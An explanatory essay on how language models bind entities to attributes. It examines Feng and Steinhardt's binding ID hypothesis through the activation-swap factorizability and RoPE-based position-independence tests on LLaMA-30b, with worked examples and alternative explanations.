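# Factorizability and position-independence tests for entity–attribute binding in language models

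## The binding task and how activations are swapped

Binding in language models means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. A model needs it whenever a text describes two or more things of the same kind. For example, suppose a text says "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". A model that registered the two names and the two countries, but not which name went with which country, could not work out where Bob lives. People face the same problem in vision. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) point out in *Slot Machines* that a person can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, although the four features are the same. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, give the example of a configuration file, where a model must remember the value of every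 variable at once.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, which they called a binding ID. They tested two predictions of this proposal on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. The first, factorizability, is that replacing the model's internal record of a single entity or attribute should change that item in the answers but not which slots are paired. The second, position independence, is that moving those records to a different apparent place in the text should not change which attribute goes with which entity.

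Both experiments work on activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text it is reading. The model's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same from text to text. The weights can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which holds across texts, but not that Alice lives in France, because the next text may put her in Thailand. The model must therefore represent the pairing of Alice and France somewhere in its activations, and the open question is in what form.

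### The task

In the binding task, a short text (the context) pairs n entities with n attributes. Feng and Steinhardt write the context as ctxt(e₀ ↔ a₀, …, eₙ₋₁ ↔ aₙ₋₁). A pair's slot is its position in the list, counting from zero. In a context that pairs Alice with France and then Bob with Thailand, the first pair fills slot 0 and the second fills slot 1. The experimenter then asks about each entity in a separate query, and the model succeeds if it puts high probability on the answer that matches the attribute in that entity's slot.

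The main tests use two pairs, a light load. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave lists of pairs to 29 usable open models of up to 12 billion parameters and found the length at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. That length was 3 pairs for the weakest models and 24 or more for the strongest.

Feng and Steinhardt's main version of the task is CAPITALS. The prompt opens with an instruction to answer briefly from the context. Two sentences like the ones about Alice and Bob follow, then a question about which city one of the two people lives in. The prompt ends with the start of the answer, "Bob lives in the city of", and the model has to supply the next token. Every name, country and capital used in the task is a single token, so each occupies a single position in the text.

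Bangkok appears nowhere in this prompt. The model must find Bob's country and then recall that country's capital from its weights, and a wrong answer could come from either step. Such errors are rare in LLaMA-30b, the 30-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments. With no intervention, it picked the correct capital of the two in at least 99% of queries, by the calibrated measure explained below. The extra step also makes the task a slightly more demanding test of binding, because the model cannot answer by copying a word from the context. What it stores about France must be good enough to support the inference from France to Paris.

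### What the model stores while it reads

A transformer language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at that token and adds its output to the vector. At any layer, the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention, a part of each layer, moves information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at some tokens and writing to it at others.

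Attention lets a token receive information only from the tokens before it, as *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) notes. The activations at "France" may therefore contain information about Alice, but those at "Alice" cannot contain information about France, which comes later. Because the question follows the context, it does not affect the context's activations. An experimenter can compute these activations once, alter them, and then add a question.

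Feng and Steinhardt write Z for the stack of residual stream vectors at a token, one vector for each layer. Z_E is the stack at an entity and Z_A the stack at an attribute. A number marks the slot, so Z_E0 belongs to Alice, Z_A0 to France, Z_E1 to Bob and Z_A1 to Thailand. They found that the token right after an entity also carries binding information about it, so Z_E covers two tokens in all their experiments. In CAPITALS these are the name and the word "lives".

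Z_context is the collection of these stacks for the whole context. All information about Alice and Bob that reaches the later tokens must pass through it.

### The activation swap

To find out what a particular stack contributes, Feng and Steinhardt replace it with one from another text and watch the answers. The method is a standard one and goes by several names: Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing" among them. With a second text about Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan, a swap of one attribute goes like this:

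1. Run the model on the target context (Alice–France, Bob–Thailand) and store its activations, Z_context.
2. Run the model on the source context (Carol–Italy, Dan–Japan) and store its activations, Z′_context.
3. In the stored target activations, replace Z_A0, the stack at "France", with Z′_A0, the stack at "Italy". Leave everything else alone.
4. Put a question after the altered context, once for each person of interest, and record the probabilities of the possible answers.

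If the model still answered "Paris" for Alice, the stack at "France" would play no role in that answer. If its answers all matched the source context, with Carol in Rome and Dan in Tokyo, that one stack would contain the entire context. Feng and Steinhardt thought both extremes implausible. The informative cases are those in between, where only some answers change, and the pattern of changes shows what the stack contained.

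Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching detects only what differs between the two texts. Carol's text has the same template as Alice's, with single-token items in the same places. Replacing the activations for "France" with those for "Italy" therefore changes the country and any information they may hold about the country's owner, but leaves the slot and token position the same.

One way the procedure differs from common practice is that Feng and Steinhardt replace a token's activations at all layers at once. In the form that *PatchLens* (2026) describes, a researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one position, then repeats the experiment across layers to find where the relevant information is. A single-layer swap would leave the original vectors in the layers below it, where the question's tokens could still attend to them. Replacing every layer removes the old item from that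 token, but it also means the experiment cannot locate the binding information in any particular layer.

The second departure is that Feng and Steinhardt freeze the later context activations at their values from the original run, so the model computes only the question and the start of the answer anew. Normally, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a patch affects everything downstream of it. If "Italy" replaced "France" in an ordinary run, the model would recompute the whole sentence about Bob with Italy in the context. Feng and Steinhardt wanted to learn how finished activations store a pairing, leaving aside how the model builds them. The frozen activations may still contain information about France, which limits what the tests can prove.

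### Scoring the answers

Feng and Steinhardt sampled 100 contexts for each evaluation and used two main measures. One is the mean log probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over contexts. For example, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 in one context and 0.1 in another, the logarithms are about −0.69 and −2.30, and their mean is about −1.50. Values closer to zero are better. When the experiment replaces items, the same mean can be calculated for any candidate answer, including both the old and the new one.

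Calibrated accuracy corrects for the known tendency of language models to favour some answers whatever the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four worked examples before each factual question and found that it repeated the last example's answer 16.1 percentage points too often and the first example's 8.5 points too often. To correct for this, they gave the model an empty input such as "N/A", checked which answers it still favoured, and rescaled accordingly. Feng and Steinhardt cite this work but use a simpler correction. For each slot, they take the median log probability of that slot's answer over all contexts and queries, and subtract it before comparing the candidates.

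An invented example with a single context shows the effect. Suppose the model leans towards whichever country comes second:

| Question about | Paris, raw | Bangkok, raw | Paris, calibrated | Bangkok, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1.6 | −1.4 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Bob | −3.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

On the raw figures, Bangkok scores higher than Paris for both questions, so the accuracy is 50%. The median is −2.3 for Paris and −0.9 for Bangkok (with only two values, the median is their midpoint). Subtracting these medians puts Paris ahead for Alice and Bangkok ahead for Bob, which raises the accuracy to 100%. The pairing was already present in the raw figures, since Paris scored much higher when the question was about Alice, but the general preference for the second slot hid it. The correction doesn't depend on the right answers, because the medians can be computed without knowing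 them.

Calibrated accuracy compares only the answers that belong to the context. With two pairs, a guess is therefore right half the time, and a model that put nearly all its probability on some third city could still score 100%. The mean log probability would be low for such a model. Feng and Steinhardt plot this measure for the factorizability and position tests, and use calibrated accuracy mainly in their later experiments.

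### The binding ID hypothesis and two rivals

The hypothesis describes what a model does with such a text in four steps:

1. For the pair in slot k, the model constructs an abstract tag, the binding ID, which does not depend on which name or country fills the slot. The number k can serve as the tag's label.
2. The activations at the entity, Z_E, encode the entity and the tag.
3. The activations at the attribute, Z_A, encode the attribute and the same tag.
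4. To answer a question about an entity, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches the entity's.

Feng and Steinhardt add the strong condition that nothing in Z_E or Z_A affects the answers except the entity or attribute and its tag. They write Γ_E(e,k) for activations that encode entity e with tag k, and Γ_A(a,k) for activations that encode attribute a with tag k. They claim that replacing the actual activations at "Alice" with Γ_E(Alice,0) would leave the model's answer to every question unchanged. Since Γ_E depends only on a name and a tag, the replacement activations should be able to come from any text with Alice in slot 0, regardless of who else appears in that text or where it says Alice lives.

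In the running example, the context is then represented by Γ_E(Alice,0), Γ_A(France,0), Γ_E(Bob,1) and Γ_A(Thailand,1). To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country that shares her tag, France, and recalls from its weights that the capital is Paris. If the countries' tags were swapped, giving Γ_A(France,1) and Γ_A(Thailand,0), the model should answer "Bangkok" for Alice.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) credits Feng and Steinhardt with first suggesting such tags. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests much the same idea on texts with two pairs. In the version it tests, the tags are ID0 and ID1, and the model reaches the answer by matching tags.

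A model could instead manage without tags in two simple ways. It could store pairings by token position. The activations at "France" would then encode France but nothing about its pairing, and the model would find "Bob" in the text and take the country a few tokens later. Or it could use direct binding, where the activations of one member of the pair contain the other member. Bogdan and Lindsey describe this possibility for "The square is red". The model might encode both "red" and "square" at the token "red", and later find the colour by looking for the token that contains "square". Because attention flows one way, the country's token in CAPITALS would have to hold the person, so the activations at "France" would encode something like "France, Alice's".

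The binding ID hypothesis predicts the results of both tests, and each test challenges a different rival hypothesis. The first test replaces "France" with "Italy", which under the binding ID hypothesis overwrites Γ_A(France,0) with Γ_A(Italy,0). The tag stays the same, so the model should now answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. If binding were direct, the stack from the source text would encode Italy as Carol's, and the model would find no country for Alice. This test doesn't rule out storage by position, which predicts the same answers as binding IDs because Italy is now in France's position.

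Changing the apparent positions distinguishes matching by tag from matching by location. If the stacks at "France" and "Thailand" trade places, a model that matches tags still answers Paris for Alice, while one that goes by location answers Bangkok. A model using direct binding would also pass this test, since the owner's name would move with the country. So passing the swap test rules out simple direct binding, and passing the position test rules out relying on location alone. LLaMA-30b passed both, though the probabilities drifted modestly when the attributes moved.

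## Factorizability: does replacing one item change only that item?

Factorizability means that a model's stored record of a text can be divided into pieces, one per entity and one per attribute, and that replacing one piece leaves the others working as before. Feng and Steinhardt define it for any two contexts c and c′ of the task. Replacing Z_A at slot k in the run on c with Z_A at slot k from the run on c′ should make the model answer every question as if it had read c with only the attribute in slot k changed to the one from c′. They write this changed context as c/.{A_k → A′_k}. Likewise, replacing Z_E at slot k with the one from c′ should make the model answer according to c/.{E_k → E′_k}.

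Factorizability requires the replacement to be complete. If "Italy" replaces "France", the model should answer "Rome" for Alice as readily as if the text had said Italy all along, so no other token may hold a copy of France that the model still uses. The replacement must also bring in only the new item. Italy was Carol's country in the source text, and no information about Carol that affects the answers may come with it.

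The definition also covers any pair of contexts, and Feng and Steinhardt rely on this in an appendix to construct the function Γ_A. To get Γ_A(Italy,0), they pick an arbitrary context with Italy in slot 0 and take the stack at that token. If stacks from different contexts behaved differently, Γ_A would have to depend on more than a country and a tag.

### Four conditions and four questions

The running example supplies four names and four countries: Alice–France and Bob–Thailand in the target context, Carol–Italy and Dan–Japan in the source. Feng and Steinhardt fix one slot, say slot 0, and compare four conditions:

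- None: the target activations stay as they are.
- Attribute: the stack at "Italy" replaces the stack at "France".
- Entity: Carol's stack replaces Alice's.
- Both: Carol and Italy replace Alice and France together.

After each change they ask about all four people, including those missing from the altered context. If the activations are factorizable, the answers should be these:

| Question about | None | Attribute | Entity | Both |
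|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Paris | Rome | no match | no match |
| Bob | Bangkok | Bangkok | Bangkok | Bangkok |
| Carol | no match | no match | Paris | Rome |
| Dan | no match | no match | no match | no match |

"No match" marks a question about a person whose stack is missing from the altered context. Factorizability doesn't predict a capital for these cells. The binding ID hypothesis suggests that the capitals' probabilities should be fairly even, because the model has no tag for that person to match to a capital.

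The swap is in slot 0, so Dan never appears in the altered context. Tokyo is never a correct answer, so both are useful controls. For a swap in slot 1, Dan and Japan replace Bob and Thailand, and Carol and Rome become the controls.

### Which answers tell the hypotheses apart

Bob's row is the same under every hypothesis because the experiment doesn't change his sentence. It shows whether the swap damages the model's answers in general, but it provides little evidence about binding. The "none" column only confirms that the model can do the task.

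The table below compares the predictions of binding IDs, storage by position and direct binding. It also includes a fourth possibility, that the model keeps a summary such as "Alice lives in France" at some other token, for example the full stop. Such a summary would survive every swap because the other context activations stay frozen. The useful cells are in the rows for Alice and Carol. Feng and Steinhardt give only the predictions for binding IDs. The predictions in the other columns are inferred from the simplest form of each alternative.

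| Swap and question | Binding IDs | Storage by position | Direct binding | Summary at another token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, Alice | Rome | Rome | no match | Paris |
| Attribute, Carol | no match | no match | Rome | no match |
| Entity, Alice | no match | no match | Paris | Paris |
| Entity, Carol | Paris | Paris | no match | no match |
| Both, Alice | no match | no match | no match | Paris |
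| Both, Carol | Rome | Rome | Rome | no match |

Replacing both members is close to transplanting a whole sentence. Carol and Italy come from the same text, so their tags and positions match, and so does any record of Carol in Italy's stack. Nearly any account of binding therefore predicts Rome for Carol. The exception is an account in which the model stores bindings in a summary elsewhere, because that summary would still connect Alice with France and contain nothing about Carol.

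Replacing one member breaks up the source pair, which would cause errors under direct binding. Italy's stack would still list Carol as the owner, leaving Alice without a country. A model asked about Carol could also match the name in the question to the owner's name and answer "Rome", even though the experimenter never put Carol's own stack into the text. If the entity were swapped instead, France's stack would still list Alice as the owner, and the model would still answer "Paris" for Alice after her own stack had been removed.

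None of the conditions distinguishes binding IDs from storage by position, because in each one the country in the right position also has the right binding ID.

### What LLaMA-30b answered

Feng and Steinhardt ran the test on LLaMA-30b, using the CAPITALS task with two pairs and 100 sampled contexts. They tested slots 0 and 1 separately and, for each question, plotted the mean log probability of each of the four capitals. This gives 128 averages (2 slots × 4 conditions × 4 questions × 4 capitals).

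In terms of the example, the untouched model assigned high log probabilities to Paris for Alice and Bangkok for Bob. After the attribute swap, it assigned a high log probability to Rome for Alice and still predicted Bangkok for Bob. After the entity and attribute were both swapped, it predicted Rome for Carol and gave roughly uniform predictions for Alice. Feng and Steinhardt take all the results, including those of the entity swap, as support for factorizability.

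The most informative of these results is that the model answers Rome for Alice after the attribute swap. Italy's stack came from a text that did not mention Alice, yet the model still connected Italy with her. This is evidence against both direct binding and a summary at another token.

The uniform predictions for Alice are further evidence that traces of France in the frozen tokens are not enough to answer the question. If they were, Paris would stand out after the swap of both members.

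A weaker trace of France could remain even when Rome is the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant components to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough to produce the output, so corrupting one of them changes nothing. They add that backup components in real models tend to make up for only part of what an intervention removes. A partial second copy of France might therefore raise the score for Paris while Rome still ranks first. Comparing Paris with Tokyo after the attribute swap would test for this. Neither is a correct answer to any of the questions at that point, but the frozen tokens come from a text about France that has nothing to do with Japan. If Paris scored well above Tokyo, some trace of France would remain, and the swap would fail the requirement that the new item arrive whole in a way that a ranking of the answers would not show.

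Paris might also lose because the model suppresses any answer that the context no longer supports, which would make the swap look cleaner than it is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for suppression in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google. They copied last-token activations into a run on a target text from another run whose correct answer did not appear in that text. When the activations came from a layer where the model had already retrieved the answer, the model gave that answer, so it was not suppressing answers missing from the text. The model and method differ from Feng and Steinhardt's, but the finding makes suppression a less likely explanation for why Paris loses.

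To meet the strict definition, the right capital must do more than rank first. If replacing the stack is equivalent to rewriting the text, Rome should be about as probable after the swap as Paris was before it. A high mean log probability is good evidence of this, because a few failures lower the mean sharply. Suppose the model gives the right capital a probability of 0.8 in all 100 contexts. The mean is then −0.22. If the swap fails in just five contexts and the probability there drops to 0.01, the mean falls to −0.44. The mean doesn't show which contexts failed, but if it is close to the mean without the swap, many outright failures are unlikely.

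Still, the definition covers any two contexts, while the experiment sampled contexts from one rigid template. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results generally hold only for the distribution of prompts in the experiment. Feng and Steinhardt repeated the test on other tasks and got mostly the same result, but the test failed on one multiple-choice task.

### Could the model answer by elimination?

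When a text has only two pairs, the model can answer by elimination. After the attribute swap, the available countries are Italy and Thailand. If the model knows that Thailand is Bob's, it can assign Italy to Alice without having stored anything linking them. After the entity swap, it can likewise assign France to Carol because Thailand is Bob's. Elimination therefore produces the same answers that factorizability predicts in the cells that were supposed to matter most.

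Feng and Steinhardt do not discuss this objection, but the uniform predictions for Alice matter a good deal in judging how far their results answer it.

In the simplest version, the model stores one link, Bob–Thailand, and gives the other country to anybody who is not Bob. After the swap of both members, Alice and Dan should both get Rome, since neither is Bob. The model would then have a definite answer for Alice, whose stack is no longer in the text, and the probabilities would not be uniform. Storing only the link in slot 0 has the same problem, because Carol–Italy would then be the known pair and Alice should get Bangkok.

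LLaMA-30b's answer of "Rome" after the attribute swap is evidence against a more careful form of elimination, in which a model stores an owner's name with each country and rules out every country that belongs to somebody else. Italy's stack still contains Carol's name in that condition, so such a model would have no country left for Alice. The same method would fit the uniform result after both swaps, where it would rule out Thailand because of Bob and Italy because of Carol.

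The version that survives adds a check. The model first establishes whether the person is in the text, and only then rules out the country that belongs to the other one. The four strategies compare like this:

| Strategy | Alice after the attribute swap | Alice after both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Match tags | Rome | uniform |
| Store only Bob–Thailand and give the other country to anyone else | Rome | Rome |
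| Rule out every country with a different owner | uniform | uniform |
| Check that the person is present, then rule out Bob's country | Rome | uniform |
| LLaMA-30b | Rome | roughly uniform |

So the uniform result counts against crude elimination but does not rule out a more elaborate form. That form is somewhat contrived. Since the swap works in slot 1 too, the model would need a usable link for each pair and would use elimination only when the experimenter had broken one of them. Still, the idea is not absurd. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that normally take no part in a task but take over when an experimenter disables the heads that usually perform it.

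Averaging over texts gives the simple eliminator one more way to fit the results. Suppose it stores the link in slot 0 for half of the texts and the link in slot 1 for the rest. When asked about Alice after both swaps, it would give Bangkok the highest probability in one half and Rome in the other. If the higher of the two probabilities is 0.90 and the lower is 0.05, both capitals have a mean log probability of about −1.55, the same as if each had a steady 21%. The averages would hide the strong preference in each half. However, Paris and Tokyo would stay far below Bangkok and Rome. Feng and Steinhardt plotted all four capitals when they called the predictions approximately uniform, which leaves little room for this explanation.

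Another experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, on Gemma-2-2b-it, gives some evidence about what models do when they cannot find a name. They took the last-token activations from a run whose question named a person missing from the target text. The model fell back on the other cue in the activations, the pair's place in the list, and its answers scattered around that place. In Feng and Steinhardt's test, the question about Alice brings no second cue, because the model computes it afresh over a context that no longer contains her stack. A failed lookup with no other cue would produce the roughly even probabilities. The parallel is loose, since the two experiments intervene at different points, but it favours lookup over elimination.

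A cleaner test would replace both countries at once and keep both names. If Italy and Japan replace France and Thailand, the model has no original pair left to reason from. A model that uses tags should still answer Rome for Alice and Tokyo for Bob, whereas one that uses elimination should show no preference. Feng and Steinhardt's factorizability test never creates this situation because it changes one slot at a time, although their later mean interventions do alter the tags in both slots together. Longer lists alone would not rule out elimination. With one country replaced among five, a model could in principle still exclude the other four, though this becomes less likely as the list grows.

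### What the swap holds fixed

The larger limitation is that the definition always takes the two stacks from the same slot. Italy, the first country in its text, replaces the first country in Alice's text. The swap therefore does not change the hypothesised tag, the order index or, in CAPITALS, the token position.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of this blind spot. Suppose a researcher patches between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads. The experiment will find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that part is the same in both runs. In the factorizability test, the shared part includes whatever marks a country as belonging to slot 0.

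The test is informative about content. The stack at the country's token determines which country the model uses, and the stack at the name and the following token determines which person. Each has this effect even when paired with an item that was not in its original text. This rules out any account in which LLaMA-30b needs an item's original partner to use that item.

The factorizability test gives little information about the tag. Italy's stack must share something with France's that connects it to Alice, unless the connection comes from the place where the experimenter puts the stack. The shared feature could be a binding ID, the fact of being the first country, or a token position a few places after Alice's name. The results fit Feng and Steinhardt's description of a tag that "is independent of the entity/attribute values", but they also fit any other label that depends only on the slot.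 Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, object that Feng and Steinhardt's 2023 study did not capture the order information in the activations that causally affects binding.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming a hypothesis with prompts that vary every variable in it. The binding ID hypothesis has two variables, the item and the tag, but this test varies only the item. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reports the opposite experiment, which keeps the item and changes the tag, in small models trained from scratch.

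The swap also changes two things together, the country and the person who lived there. The model gave Italy to Alice despite Carol's connection with Italy, which makes the swap's success more impressive in one respect. But the swap can't show that Italy's stack didn't contain that connection. If the stack held both a tag and Carol's name, the two would point to different people, and the result would show only that the tag had the stronger effect. Isolating the owner's influence requires keeping the country and its slot the same and changing only the person. If "France" in slot 0 belongs to Alice in one text and to Carol in another, factorizability implies that swapping the two stacks should change no answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a swap of this kind, using objects and lettered boxes, and found that the identity of the paired item matters in Gemma-2-2b-it.

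The definition of factorizability only requires swaps within the same slot, and a swap across slots shows how much depends on this rule. Suppose "Japan" from slot 1 of the source text replaces "France" in slot 0 of the target. A model that uses location should answer "Tokyo" for Alice and "Bangkok" for Bob. A model that matches tags should find no country for Alice and two for Bob, because "Japan" keeps its slot 1 tag.

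## Position independence: does moving the activations change the answer?

The factorizability test could not distinguish binding IDs from storage by position, because "Italy" was put in exactly the same position as "France". Feng and Steinhardt therefore ran a second test, which keeps all the stored activations and changes only where in the text some of them appear to be.

### Three meanings of position

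"Position" can mean token position, order index or place within a sentence.

Token position is the index of a token in the whole text. If "Alice" is token 20 and each word and full stop counts as one token, "France" is token 27, "Bob" is 29 and "Thailand" is 36. Order index counts only items of the same kind, so Alice is the first name and Thailand the second country, however many words come before them. Place within a sentence is grammatical. In CAPITALS, each name is the subject of a sentence that ends with that person's country.

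Changing the wording of a prompt can separate token position, order index and sentence membership. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* puts phrases such as "I will find out that" in front of a list, which increases the position of every later token without changing the order index. Feng and Steinhardt's PARALLEL task names both people and then both countries in one sentence, so Alice and France no longer have their own sentence but are still the first name and the first country.

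The position test changes only token position. The model computed the stack of activations at "France" when France was the first country in the text and appeared in Alice's sentence. If the stack encodes either fact, that information moves with it.

### How rotary position encoding works

In attention, each token computes a query from its residual stream, and every token it can attend to supplies a key and a value. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, multiplied by these weights. Apart from the rule that a token cannot attend to later tokens, none of these steps depends on where the tokens are, so the model needs some way to encode position.

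Many earlier models add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Position then becomes part of the residual stream, where an experimenter cannot easily change it without disturbing the rest. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu et al., 2021) proposed rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the LLaMA models use. At every layer, RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. It leaves the values unchanged and adds nothing to the residual stream.

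With two-dimensional vectors, the rule is easy to write down. Let RoPE turn vectors by θ per token, so that it turns a query at position m by mθ and a key at position n by nθ. If the key was at an angle φ from the query before the rotation, the score is

score = |q| |k| cos(φ + (n − m)θ).

Only the distance n − m appears in the formula. Shifting both tokens by the same amount changes nothing.

Suppose θ = 0.1 radians per token, the query is at position 30, and the query and key are identical unit vectors before rotation (so φ = 0). If the key is at position 5, the two are 2.5 radians apart after rotation and the score is cos(2.5), about −0.80. Moving the key to position 15 reduces the angle between them to 1.5 radians and raises the score to about 0.07. The token's stored activation is the same in both cases, and only the angle of rotation changes.

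Real queries and keys have many dimensions. RoPE divides these into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed, from one radian per token for the fastest to roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian for the slowest. The total score is the sum of the pairs' scores. A move of nine tokens, the distance between Alice and Bob, turns the fastest pair by nine radians, well over a full circle, and barely turns the slowest.

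In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) examined how Google's trained Gemma 7B model uses these speeds. The model relied mostly on the slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. A few attention heads used the fast pairs to attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token. If LLaMA-30b is similar, a move of nine tokens would barely affect a head that compares tags through slow pairs, but a head that attends a fixed distance away would attend to the wrong item.

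### Moving the stored activations

Because RoPE applies position separately at each layer, Feng and Steinhardt can give a stored stack a new apparent position. The score between a question token at position m and a context token at position n is

(R_m W_q x_m)ᵀ (R_n W_k x_n),

where x is the activation, W_q and W_k are the weights that produce queries and keys, and R is the rotation for a position. To move the context token to position n*, they replace R_n with R_n* and keep x_n. The values have no rotation, so the move changes how much attention the question's tokens pay to a stack without changing what they can read from it.

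Moving a stack may produce a context that doesn't correspond to any possible text. Feng and Steinhardt treat the context as a set of position–stack pairs, so two stacks can have the same position. For example, if Alice's stack moves from position 20 to 23, it shares that position with the stack for the word "the".

They write X_E0 and X_E1 for the original positions of the two entities. The intervention is

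{X_E0 → x, X_E1 → X_E1 − (x − X_E0)}, for x from X_E0 to X_E1.

At x = 20, Alice and Bob are in their original places. At x = 23, Alice is at 23 and Bob at 26. By x = 26 they have passed each other, and at x = 29 they have swapped places. A separate run swaps France and Thailand in the same way, between positions 27 and 36. Moving only one kind of item at a time matters because if the names and countries were swapped together, Alice would still be seven tokens before France, and a model that relied on distance would give its usual answers.

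At the fully exchanged point, the possible mechanisms predict these answers about Alice:

| What determines the pairing | Names exchanged | Countries exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tags in the activations | Paris | Paris |
| Distance from name to country | Bangkok | Bangkok |
| Order worked out from apparent positions | Bangkok | Bangkok |
| Order recorded in the activations | Paris | Paris |
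| Owner's name recorded with the country | Paris | Paris |

Feng and Steinhardt contrast tags with position, and the finer distinctions follow from what the intervention leaves unchanged. The two rows about order differ because the test changes only token position. A model could work out that Thailand is the second country by comparing the countries' apparent positions when it processes the question, in which case the exchange would lead it to the wrong answer. If the model had already stored "second country" in Thailand's stack, the exchange would have no effect.

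### The result on LLaMA-30b

Feng and Steinhardt ran the test on CAPITALS with two pairs and plotted the mean log probabilities at each step of the move. Exchanging the names made almost no difference, while exchanging the countries made a small difference that seemed to be part of a gradual trend over the whole range of moves. Neither exchange came close to the complete reversal they would have expected if position alone encoded the pairing.

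The result for names also makes it less likely that the model combines tags with distance. If it did, and both normally favoured Paris for Alice, distance would favour Bangkok after the exchange, so Paris should lose some probability even if it stayed ahead. The log probabilities hardly moved, so the apparent positions of the names seem to contribute very little.

The results for the countries are less clear. Feng and Steinhardt first describe position independence as the prediction that rearranging the stacks has no effect on the output, and the countries narrowly fail that test. The countries do meet the weaker requirement that the pairing stays the same, provided that the drift doesn't depend on which person lives in which country.

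### Is the drift only a bias?

Feng and Steinhardt interpret the drift as a position-dependent bias. When a country moved to a later position, the log probability of its capital rose whichever person the question was about. If the model instead stored pairings by location, moving France into Thailand's place should make Paris more likely for Bob and less likely for Alice.

In a made-up example, before the exchange, a capital's log probability is 2 higher when it is the right answer than when it is the wrong one, and the later country has an advantage of 0.5.

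| Question and capital | Before | After, if there is only a bias | After, if location determines the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Paris | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Alice, Bangkok | −2.5 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Bob, Paris | −3.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Bob, Bangkok | −0.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

If there is only a bias, Paris gains 0.5 for both people. If location determines the pairing, Paris gains 2.5 for Bob and loses 1.5 for Alice. LLaMA-30b's drift is in the same direction as the bias column.

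The shared direction of the drift is not quite enough to establish position independence, though. If Paris rose by 0.5 for Alice and by 0.9 for Bob, the extra 0.4 for Bob could be a small contribution from location. Unequal rises could also come from a pure bias, because a log probability cannot exceed zero. An increase in log odds that lifts a capital from 5% to 8% raises its log probability by 0.47, while the same increase lifts a capital from 90% to about 94% and raises its log probability by only 0.04. A fairer comparison would subtract Bangkok's log probability from Paris's within each question and check that the difference shifts equally for Alice and Bob. Feng and Steinhardt argue from the shared direction and do not report this comparison.

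Feng and Steinhardt give two reasons for calling it a bias. One is that RoPE itself could cause it. Su and colleagues argue that RoPE weakens the connection between tokens as the distance between them grows. The question comes after the context, so moving a country later also moves it closer to the question. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that this decay could favour the nearer country when the model selects which of the two to attend to.

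This explanation is weaker than it looks, because Su and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of the score, and only that limit tends to fall with distance. The score itself can rise while the limit falls. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any query and any chosen distance, some key receives the most attention at exactly that distance. They also show that the average score for random queries and keys is zero at every distance. Decay does appear if the query and key already point the same way, as they did in the example above. But if the key starts 2.5 radians ahead of the query and the query is at position 30, the key's score is 1.00 at position 5 and only 0.54 at position 15, so moving the key closer lowers its score. *LLM Biases* (2026) likewise concludes that RoPE can produce a positional bias without a general preference for early or late tokens.

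A whole transformer does not necessarily favour later text either. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, favours early tokens increasingly with depth, because early tokens influence later ones both directly and through every token in between. In their analysis, RoPE's decay within each layer counteracts this bias. These opposing effects matter less in the position test, because the context is frozen and the indirect routes between its tokens do not change. The drift must begin with the altered rotations that the question's tokens encounter. RoPE is therefore the right place to look for a cause, but the known theory does not predict that later countries should gain. Feng and Steinhardt leave predicting the size of the bias from RoPE's parameters to future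 work.

### Two ways to correct for it

The other reason is that one can recover the right answers without knowing them in advance. Feng and Steinhardt describe two ways to do this.

Calibrated accuracy uses a correction that subtracts each capital's average log probability over the questions about Alice and Bob. In the "before" column of the invented example, this gives +1.0 for each right capital and −1.0 for each wrong one. After the exchange, the bias column gives the same values, but in the location column the right capitals get −1.0 and the wrong ones +1.0. The correction removes a preference for a place in the text, but it cannot undo a reversed pairing.

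Subtracting each capital's average score assumes that position shifts the score by about the same amount whoever the question is about. It also requires a balanced set of questions. If the experimenter asked only about Alice, the average for Paris would contain most of the evidence that she lives in France, and subtracting it would remove that evidence.

Calibrated accuracy can also miss a partial effect of position. Suppose the exchange reduced the corrected scores from +1.0 and −1.0 to +0.2 and −0.2. Accuracy would still be 100%, even though the margin in favor of the right answer had shrunk by four fifths. High calibrated accuracy after the exchange therefore shows that the pairing survived, but not that position contributed nothing to it.

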